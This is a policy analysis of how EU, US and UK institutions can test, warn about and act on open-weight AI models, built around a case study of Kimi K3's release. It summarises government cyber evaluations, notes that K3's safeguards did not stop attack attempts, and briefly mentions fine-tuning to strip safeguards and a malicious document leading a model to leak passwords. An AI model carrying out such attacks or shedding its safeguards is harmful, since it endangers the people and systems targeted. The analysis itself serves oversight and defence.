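No qualified alert appears to be public. The same page, which the Commission last updated on 5 November, doesn't mention one. This is weak evidence that the panel hasn't sent any, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The panel could therefore send an alert, and the AI Office could close it, without the public learning of either.

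Some secrecy is sensible while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed. But once copies of an open-weight model have spread, its users can do more to protect themselves than its developer can do for them, and a confidential alert doesn't reach them.

### Ten days with Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how little time there may be for an alert before a model's weights are published. Moonshot AI put the hosted model online on 16 July, six weeks after the Commission appointed the panel. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It published them on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that compares the designs of recent models.

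| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launched the hosted model | The model's answers and Moonshot's benchmark scores |
| 23 July | British and American government testers published a cyber assessment | The same, plus the testers' results |
| 26 July | Moonshot published the weights | The model itself |
| 2 August | The Commission gained its full enforcement powers | The model itself |

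The panel could have considered either ground for an alert. The second ground, that K3 met the conditions for systemic risk, depended on its training compute and general abilities.

Outsiders could not estimate the compute well at launch. Moonshot had disclosed K3's total parameter count, 2.8 trillion, but not how many parameters were active for each token or how much data it had used, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The LessWrong discussion *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* used a figure of 65 billion active parameters. The true figure is 104.2 billion, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report.

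The amount of training data is still missing from that summary, but the previous model gives a rough guide. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 used the same amount, the usual formula gives:

6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the threshold of 10^25. K3 would cross it with 16 trillion tokens, about 3% more than K2 used, and compute used outside the main training run counts too. K3 therefore very probably exceeds the threshold, but this is an inference that assumes Moonshot used at least as much data as before. With the earlier guess of 65 billion active parameters, the same calculation gives 6.0 × 10^24. A panel member who relied on that guess during the ten days could reasonably have concluded that K3 was well below the threshold.

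Raw compute may also understate what K3 can do. Moonshot claims that better design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability.

K3's benchmark scores, available from the first day, were a better basis for an alert. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than the best hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Moonshot's own table, K3 beat both on several tests, including SWE Marathon, which covers long programming tasks (42.0 against 35.0 and 39.0), and BrowseComp, which covers finding information online (91.2 against 88.0 and 90.4). The Act doesn't specify how many abilities must match those of the most advanced models, but these scores give "reason to suspect" that K3 qualified.

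### What the testers found before the weights came out

The other possible ground for an alert, a concrete risk, required evidence of danger. Moonshot's launch post had almost none. It listed dozens of scores for programming, office work and vision, but no tests of whether K3 could help with biological or cyber attacks. It did warn that K3 could be too proactive and might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were unclear.

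The first published government evidence came a week later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities while the weights were still private. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

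The institutes also ran their simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four models had done so before, all of them hosted, so K3 is apparently the first open-weight model to succeed in these tests. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

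K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying, and at a true rate of 10%, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that was built in deliberately, so most real companies should be harder to attack.

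The way Moonshot hosted K3 also limited the assessment to a selection of cyber tests. The institutes published nothing on biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, and they assessed only the hosted model, not fine-tuned versions. They revised their report on 12 August, so some of its details may not have been available in July.

Moonshot had done some cyber testing of its own, but it planned to publish its technical report together with the weights. According to arxiviq, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed to produce a working exploit on 75% of tasks that involved taking control of an operating system's core. The government results were broadly similar, with K3 good at finding flaws but often failing to complete an attack. If the report came out as planned, outsiders learned Moonshot's results only once they could download the model.

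### Whether an alert could have come in time

No public document shows whether the panel discussed K3 in July, so the rest is a reconstruction from the rules.

The panel could legally have issued an alert within ten days. No rule requires it to request information first, and none sets a minimum time for preparing an alert or voting on it. Members could have written one from the benchmark table on 16 July, arguing that K3 probably met the conditions for systemic risk. They could also have waited for the government results on 23 July and argued that K3 would give everyone a better tool for cyberattacks than any already available to download. Waiting would have left them three days, two of them at a weekend, to draft the alert and collect 31 votes.

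Neither alert would likely have changed the release. The AI Office would have needed a complete alert by 12 July, four days before Moonshot launched the model, for its two weeks to end by 26 July. A request for information would have been even slower. If the panel had submitted one on launch day, the AI Office could have taken until 30 July just to decide whether to forward it.

The AI Office could have moved faster than the rules required, but it could not yet have ordered anything, because the Commission's full enforcement powers began a week after the weights were released. The AI Office could have asked Moonshot to wait, but Moonshot, which has not signed the Code of Practice, could have refused.

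An alert about a concrete risk would probably not have won a majority either. The government testers found K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the best hosted models, and many panel members might have thought one success on an undefended network too little to justify an alert. Others could have replied that companies were monitoring the hosted models, while K3 would soon have no such oversight. An alert about classification would have been easier to defend, but the public would have learned nothing new about the danger from it.

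The Commission's powers are now in force, so an alert today could lead to a formal demand or order, but the timing has hardly improved. If the panel had sent a complete alert on the day Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the AI Office's deadline would have fallen on 28 August, the day the weights were due to be released.

The panel could save time by doing more of the work before a launch. Members could use results from hosted models to agree which test results would justify an alert and to draft most of its text. They could also adopt a silence procedure with a deadline of a day or two. A result like the one published on 23 July could then go to a vote the same afternoon, though the AI Office would still have to act much faster than its two-week limit.

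## Independent researchers and government institutes outside the panel

Most people who test AI models for dangers work outside both the developer and the EU's scientific panel. They work at universities, small non-profits, companies that developers hire, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. None of them can make a developer delay publishing a model's weights. Some can test a model before its release if the developer agrees. The others usually start once the model is public, and must then persuade someone with more power to act on their findings.

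### Evaluators whom the developer appoints

In the EU, outside testers are most likely to see a model early if its developer has signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must finish before placing a model on the market.

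The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also keep information secure and protect any commercial secrets they see. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions.

The company has to give evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, this can include access to the model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. The chapter does not explicitly require companies to give evaluators the weights, but it does require tests to match what likely attackers could do, and it mentions fine-tuning as one method. If a company plans to publish the weights, its evaluators should therefore at least be able to fine-tune the model.

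Giving them to evaluators before release creates a security problem, because the company normally has to encrypt the weights and track every copy until it publishes them. Evaluators could avoid this by working on the company's own computers. The company might then see what they were testing, but the chapter forbids it from storing or analysing their test inputs and outputs without permission.

The chapter doesn't specify who pays the evaluators. It requires the developer to provide adequate resources, including computing budgets and engineering support, so much of the cost will probably fall on the developer, which is in tension with the evaluators' financial independence. A single fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would be, and the chapter sets no limit on that share. Even a firm with several clients may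 hesitate to write a report that would lose it the next contract.

A government institute has less reason to worry about this and could presumably serve as an evaluator, since the definition of independence does not exclude public bodies. Its tests would count only for the risks they covered. If an institute tested a model only for cyberattack risks, the company would still need another evaluator to test for harmful manipulation.

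### When a company can do without them

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early enough and failed to appoint any. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. A signatory that fails to appoint evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

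This second exception is reasonable for a small company that no evaluator wants to work with, and such a company can also ask the AI Office for help. But it could matter a great deal for open-weight models. Few organisations can imitate a well-funded attacker, so this is the kind of tester companies are most likely not to find. A company could also make failure more likely by offering too little money or time. The AI Office has some protection against this, because a company without evaluators must explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for the exception.

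If evaluators take part, the company must include their available reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. The company can reject their advice, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings affected its decision to release the model.

The AI Office may not receive the Model Report until after the model's release. An evaluator could warn the developer in May against publishing the weights, and the AI Office might not read that warning until June, after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

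None of this binds developers that have not signed the Code, such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Article 55's adversarial testing requirement does apply to them, but it does not require outside testers.

### What experts thought of outside audits in 2024

Outside audits had wide support among experts while the Code was still a draft. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues hoped to inform the Code when they surveyed 76 experts on measures developers could take (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024).

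The researchers collected possible measures from earlier publications. Fifteen people who attended a workshop in California rated a first list of 37, and the researchers then reduced it to 27. The 76 experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They stated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks:

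- disruption of critical sectors;
- harm to democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- harmful bias and discrimination.

They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose the combination of up to ten measures that they would prefer.

For a third-party audit, the survey described an outside assessment of the model's safety before deployment. The auditors could be governments or private bodies, and they would be able to fine-tune the model through the developer's service or have other suitable access. Between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that such audits would work, depending on the risk, and 98% thought them feasible. Several other measures did about as well:

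| Measure | Agreement that it would work, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |

The ranges overlap so much that the survey does not show outside audits to be better than a careful assessment by the developer. It suggests that experts wanted both. The list also included two kinds of access for vetted outside researchers, but neither was among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritized. The experts apparently had more confidence in formal audits than in researcher access.

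The result is weaker evidence about what audits achieve in practice, because the experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised it. These assumptions are generous for a voluntary code with an exception for failed searches. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people might have had more to say about cost and delay.

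The questions were also about large general-purpose models as a whole, and some answers do not apply to downloadable ones. Input and output filters, for example, were among the eight priorities but do little for an open-weight model. Audits before release apply much better because they take place while the developer still has the only copy.

### Testing after release

The Code also provides for outside testing once a model is on the market. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators.

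Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access, so a developer that does so has already done much of what the Code requires. But the published weights may not include the version with the fewest safeguards. If the developer has a helpful-only version, it can share that with a few evaluators under tighter security without publishing it. Outsiders could try to make their own from the public weights, but the developer's may well be better and would save them weeks of work.

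"Free" access to a downloadable model does not cover the cost of running it, which can be high. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, four weeks of continuous use would cost about $20,000. Fine-tuning would need more memory and cost more. Unless the developer also offers computing time, a university or charitable funder has to pay for it.

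Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

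Those six weeks give the developer of a hosted model time to fix the fault. They help less with an open-weight model, because the people running copies may want to know about the fault at once. A delay still helps if publication would teach attackers a new method, and the Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

### Where a researcher can send a warning

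The AI Office has opened three channels for reports and complaints. None of them fits a researcher at a European university who downloads a new model and finds that it can do something dangerous, if she has never worked for the developer and sells no products that use the model.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover the duties of general-purpose model providers? | Anonymous? |
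|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model | Yes | No |

The complaints tool is open to her, but it handles complaints about AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a recruitment program. According to Help Net Security, it excludes Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. She could complain about some products built on the model, but not about the developer's failure to test the model.

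The whistleblower tool covers model providers. People with inside knowledge, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can send a report through a secure inbox in any EU language, then follow its progress and answer questions without giving their names. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated channel with anonymous communication when they finished the text in July 2025.

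An external evaluator hired by a developer can probably use this tool, since contractors can. It may be the fastest way to warn the AI Office before release, because the evaluator does not have to wait for the Model Report. But anonymity offers limited protection. If only two firms have tested a model, the developer can easily guess which one made the report. The evaluator also has to consider what its confidentiality agreement allows.

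Under Article 89(2) of the Act, a downstream company, meaning one that has built a product on the model, can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties. The company must show that it qualifies, give its reasons and email a signed form, along with any supporting evidence.

The researcher can't file such a complaint herself, but she may be able to find a company that will. This should be easier with an open-weight model, since any business can build on one without asking the developer. But the company would have to put its name to the complaint, and it might not want to tell its customers that its product contains a dangerous model.

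The complaint would also have to allege that the provider had broken a rule, and discovering a danger does not prove that. The provider might have found the same danger, assessed it properly and judged it acceptable. To argue that it had not, the researcher would need to know what the provider tested. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and other providers have made no such commitment.

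### What is left for a researcher without a connection

An independent researcher has no formal channel, but she can write to the AI Office, which is free to use good evidence from any source. She has no right to a decision, and no deadline applies. She can also approach members of the scientific panel, whose names are public. They could start preparing an alert or ask for a hearing at which she might speak, but she can't demand either.

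If the developer has signed the Code, publishing the findings may have more legal effect than any of these. Signatories must update a Model Report when something undermines their case for the model's safety. One example the European Commission gives is new evidence that an assessment was materially inaccurate. A convincing paper by a doctoral student who has no standing to complain could therefore oblige the developer to reassess its model.

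The new assessment comes too late to change copies of an open-weight model already in circulation, but it can still affect whether the company publishes the next version or a larger model in the same family. A developer that has not signed the Code has no equivalent duty to update a Model Report, so the researcher would have to hope that the AI Office, customers or journalists put pressure on it.

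All of these routes work better after release, because before then a researcher with no connection to the developer usually has nothing to test, except perhaps a hosted version.

### Early access in the United States

The United States relies more on a government institute, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It did most of its published work as CAISI.

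In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements from 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

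This gives CAISI a regular way to examine American models before the public can use them, which the EU's scientific panel lacks. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company can refuse access or release a model against the centre's advice. They also leave out some important publishers of open-weight models, since the five companies do not include Meta, Nvidia, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

CAISI's position is not very secure either. It has no permanent basis in law, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that bills to give it one had not passed. Politics can also affect who runs it. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

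In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The order followed Anthropic's warning in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Officials spent the next two months writing the framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it was finished. The White House did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

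Companies may find it hard to refuse the government's review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review, especially if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework. The American government can therefore influence the release of a hosted model without a law that lets it forbid the release, though it has much less influence over a company in Beijing.

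### Which open-weight models the exemption covers

On 4 August, White House officials explained the framework to AI companies in a private meeting. People familiar with the discussions told journalists that open-weight models would be exempt, but the reports differ on which ones.

Ramkumar described an exemption for open models made by American companies, as did Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, emphasised Chinese open models. A Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, described a general exemption, as did Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's Politico story, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026).

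The reports are compatible. Ramkumar gives the most precise version of the rule, under which the government wants to see only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. This excludes Nvidia's Nemotron models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models because anyone can download them. Kimi is also excluded because Moonshot is Chinese. Despite its headline, The Straits Times also refers to a decision to spare open-weight models in general.

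The exemption therefore most likely covers open-weight models from any country, but the evidence is second-hand. All five reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to several journalists, so the reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check the text, and Hess reported that the White House had no plans to release it.

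The condition about state-of-the-art abilities might have excluded most open-weight models even without an exemption. British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best hosted models at building cyberattacks, so it probably would not have met the condition. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

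The exemption covers only the White House framework, not CAISI's separate agreements with the five companies. OpenAI, for instance, could still show the centre its next open-weight model before publishing it. CAISI also doesn't need permission to test weights that are already public.

No later change to the exemption appears to be public, but American policy is under review. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a White House group with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations should arrive in early 2027. Shortly before the announcement, AI companies signed voluntary commitments that include independent external audits. The commitments might cover open-weight models that the testing framework leaves out, but it is unclear how the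 companies will apply them.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI has published assessments of several open-weight models, all of them Chinese. Most came after the weights were public:

| Model | Release | CAISI's assessment | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, including V3.1 | Before the assessment | Before that of Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
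| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | After release | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Tested in April 2026 | About eight months behind the best models |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July, 22 days later | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted on 16 July 2026, weights on 26 July | 23 July, with AISI | Better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model |

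Kimi K3 is the exception, because its earlier hosted launch let the testers publish their results before the weights came out.

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro was also fast, with testing done in the month of the model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Such speed helps warn defenders, but people could already download the model while CAISI was testing it.

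CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, twice the four-month average that Epoch AI estimated for early 2026. The two estimates are not directly comparable because CAISI measured a single model and used different benchmarks. Still, a government that relied on the longer estimate might overestimate how much time it has to prepare.

The centre also has a political role. NIST says the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. NIST's announcement of the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation included a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates".

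This doesn't make the test results wrong. CAISI has also published findings less flattering to American companies, such as Kimi K3's progress, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat many of its tests on the public weights. But its published comparisons are mostly about how far Chinese models trail American ones. A European official deciding whether a model poses systemic risk would also want to know what the model could do after fine-tuning, and whether an American open-weight model had the same problem.

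CAISI is also working on better tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, so the same answer might help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop.

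Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Open-weight models make it easier to keep questions secret, because a tester with the weights can run the whole test on a computer that the developer never sees. Testing a hosted model requires sending it the questions and trusting the developer not to keep them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund its work. AISI tests advanced models, studies safeguards and advises the government on serious risks. It is not a regulator and does not license models. No British law requires developers to show AISI a model or wait for its results before releasing it.

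AISI's access depends on how a developer releases a model. Before any release, it needs the developer's consent. Once a hosted version is available, it can test that version, as it did with Kimi K3. After the weights are public, it can do everything it considers necessary for a proper audit, including fine-tuning the model and studying its internal workings. It can do this before release only if the developer hands over the weights.

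AISI has been very good at attracting people who can do this work. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter cited it as an example for the AI Office, while pointing out that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". AISI had its own headhunters, paid technical staff far more than is usual in government, hired quickly and sent people to California to recruit in person. It had attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

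The AI Office has the opposite problem: it has legal powers but a small safety team. Cooperation would help both institutions, and the Code offers one way to bring British findings into the EU's system. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The European Commission gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Britain helped to found, as an example.

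AISI's findings could affect a release in the EU even though AISI has no power of its own there. If AISI found that a kind of fine-tuning made models much better at cyberattacks, a signatory to the Code would have to consider that before publishing its next set of weights, though it could still conclude that the risk was acceptable. A developer that hadn't signed could ignore the finding until the AI Office asked about it.

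AISI also has to be careful about how it warns people. If it announces that a downloadable model is unusually good at breaking into networks, it helps defenders prepare but also tells criminals which model to download. It can privately warn the developer of a hosted model and allow time for a repair, but when the weights are published, it might do better to brief software companies and network operators first so that they can repair their own systems.

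## What can be done once the weights have been copied

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, require changes and fine its provider. These powers work well on a hosted model, where the provider controls every copy, but much less well on a downloadable one, because the provider can't delete files from other people's computers. Some of the most useful help has to come from businesses that the powers don't cover, such as model repositories and cloud companies.

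### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information to check that it meets its duties. A request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. For a hosted model, the answers could include records of how people use it. For a downloadable model, the Commission can still ask what the provider tested before release, but the provider has no usage records for private copies.

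If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The article also allows it to evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, the office must consult the AI Board first.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, along with any other access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. These are major new powers for a hosted model. If the weights are public, the AI Office can download them like anyone else, though it may still want the developer's training records or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

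The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can choose members of the scientific panel without a call for applications. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. This rule protects independence but may count against the evaluators who tested the model before release and know it best.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

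The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the distinction is useful for models too. Withdrawal stops further distribution, while recall aims to get a product back from its users or disable it. The provider of an open-weight model can withdraw it by deleting the files from its repository page, but to recall it, the provider would have to contact people it usually can't identify.

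In urgent cases, such as imminent serious harm to health, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the rules, so evidence of danger alone is not enough. The implementing act specifically lists preventing a model from reaching the market as a reason for such an order. This suggests that the Commission can act on a finished model before release, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also evaluate a model at that stage. An interim order is probably the Commission's best tool against a dangerous open-weight release, if the AI Office learns of the breach in time.

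Article 101 backs up these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The 7% maximum given in some accounts comes from Article 99 and applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring. Under Article 101, the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be three-quarters of its turnover, though fines must be proportionate.

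Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It has five years from the breach to decide, and investigative steps can extend this to ten. A fine can't repair a copied model, but a developer deciding whether to publish knows it may have to pay years later. For open-weight models, this deterrent may be the main benefit of Article 101.

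| Power | Hosted model | Weights on a public repository | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information (91) | Test results and usage records | Test results and perhaps download counts | Almost nothing about individual copies |
| Evaluate (92) | The provider must give access | The AI Office can download the model and test it | The results may not apply to modified copies |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (93) | The provider can switch the model off | The provider can delete its own upload | The provider can only ask people to delete or update them |
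| Fine (101) | Puts pressure on the provider to repair the model | Puts pressure on the provider to remove the files | No direct effect |

### A flaw found after 30 days

Suppose an Asian company publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk on 1 March 2027 and also sells access to a hosted version. By 31 March, people have downloaded the files 400,000 times, about as many downloads as GLM-5.3 gets in a month. That day, a researcher in Ghent discovers that an hour of fine-tuning makes the model very good at breaking into a records system that many European hospitals use.

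| Who | What it can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Restrict the hosted version, delete its upload, publish a safer model and warn users | Every copy on somebody else's hardware |
| The repository | Remove the model and known derivatives, and notify account holders who downloaded them | Other repositories, file-sharing networks and renamed copies it fails to recognise |
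| A cloud host | Stop offering the model as a service and close abusive accounts | Copies on customers' own hardware, and often those on chips it rents out |
| A company using the model | Replace the model in its product and warn its customers | Everyone else's copies |
| The AI Office | Question the developer, test the model, seek its withdrawal and alert national authorities | Private copies, especially outside the EU |

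The most urgent step is to tell the company that makes the hospital software about the weakness. Once hospitals have repaired it, it matters much less who has the model. The researcher and the developer should therefore avoid publishing details of the attack until the repair is ready, even though most people running the model won't hear about the problem for a while.

The files should also be taken down quickly. At an average of 13,000 downloads a day, a three-week delay would allow about 280,000 more. Download counts overstate how many people have copies, because one company's servers may download the same files many times, but some of the extra downloads would go to people who did not yet have the model.

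The AI Office might not be able to order a withdrawal immediately. If the developer never tested fine-tuned versions, that could be prima facie evidence of a breach and justify interim measures. If it tested them properly and missed this weakness, it may not have broken any rule. The Commission could then ask for a withdrawal under Article 93, which allows this where "necessary and appropriate". The developer could challenge that decision.

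The repository could remove the files the same day. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider, so Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't give the Commission power over the repository. The AI Office could ask the repository to remove the files voluntarily, or it could rely on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content. A model published in breach of the AI Act might count as illegal content, but this argument is weaker if the developer followed the rules.

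Removing the original upload does not remove its derivatives, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that copies also spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer which model a derivative came from. A repository could use these methods to find relabelled copies, though people can defeat them with some effort. People also often upload derivatives without the original licence restrictions.

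Cloud hosts have more influence over the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run one. If the main cloud companies stopped offering the model, many casual users would lose access. A customer who rents chips and loads a private copy would be harder to stop, since the host normally doesn't inspect what customers run and businesses would object if it did. A well-funded group with its own hardware could keep running the model.

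Tse and colleagues divide people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Takedowns are most useful against ordinary users, who depend on versions that others have prepared.

Public warnings work much better for flaws that harm a model's users than for abilities that attackers want to keep. A European company that uses the model for customer service has little reason to replace it if the flaw doesn't affect its product. But if the flaw let a malicious document make the model reveal customers' passwords, honest users would want the corrected version. A warning would then protect many of them, even though nobody could force them to update.

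### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who modifies a model can become the legal provider of the modified version. According to Tse and colleagues, the underlying test is whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission applies this test through a compute threshold, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

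This threshold is very high. On the earlier estimate, Kimi K3's main training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so a company modifying K3 would have to use more than a third of that, or 3.2 × 10^24. DeepSeek used roughly that much to train V3 from scratch. If a modifier can't determine or estimate the original developer's computation, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) covers these rules. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

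Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the test requires. The retraining attack in the Deep Ignorance experiments used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so it took roughly one six-hundredth of the required computation. The person who makes a model most dangerous will therefore almost never become its provider under this test.

The Commission set the computation threshold high to spare businesses that make harmless changes. Even modifiers who meet it need to document only their own changes. Someone who adapts a model to Estonian should not have to document how another company trained it. But the amount of computation used to modify a model has little to do with how dangerous the result is. A better test could be whether someone deliberately removed safeguards from a model with systemic risk and published the result.

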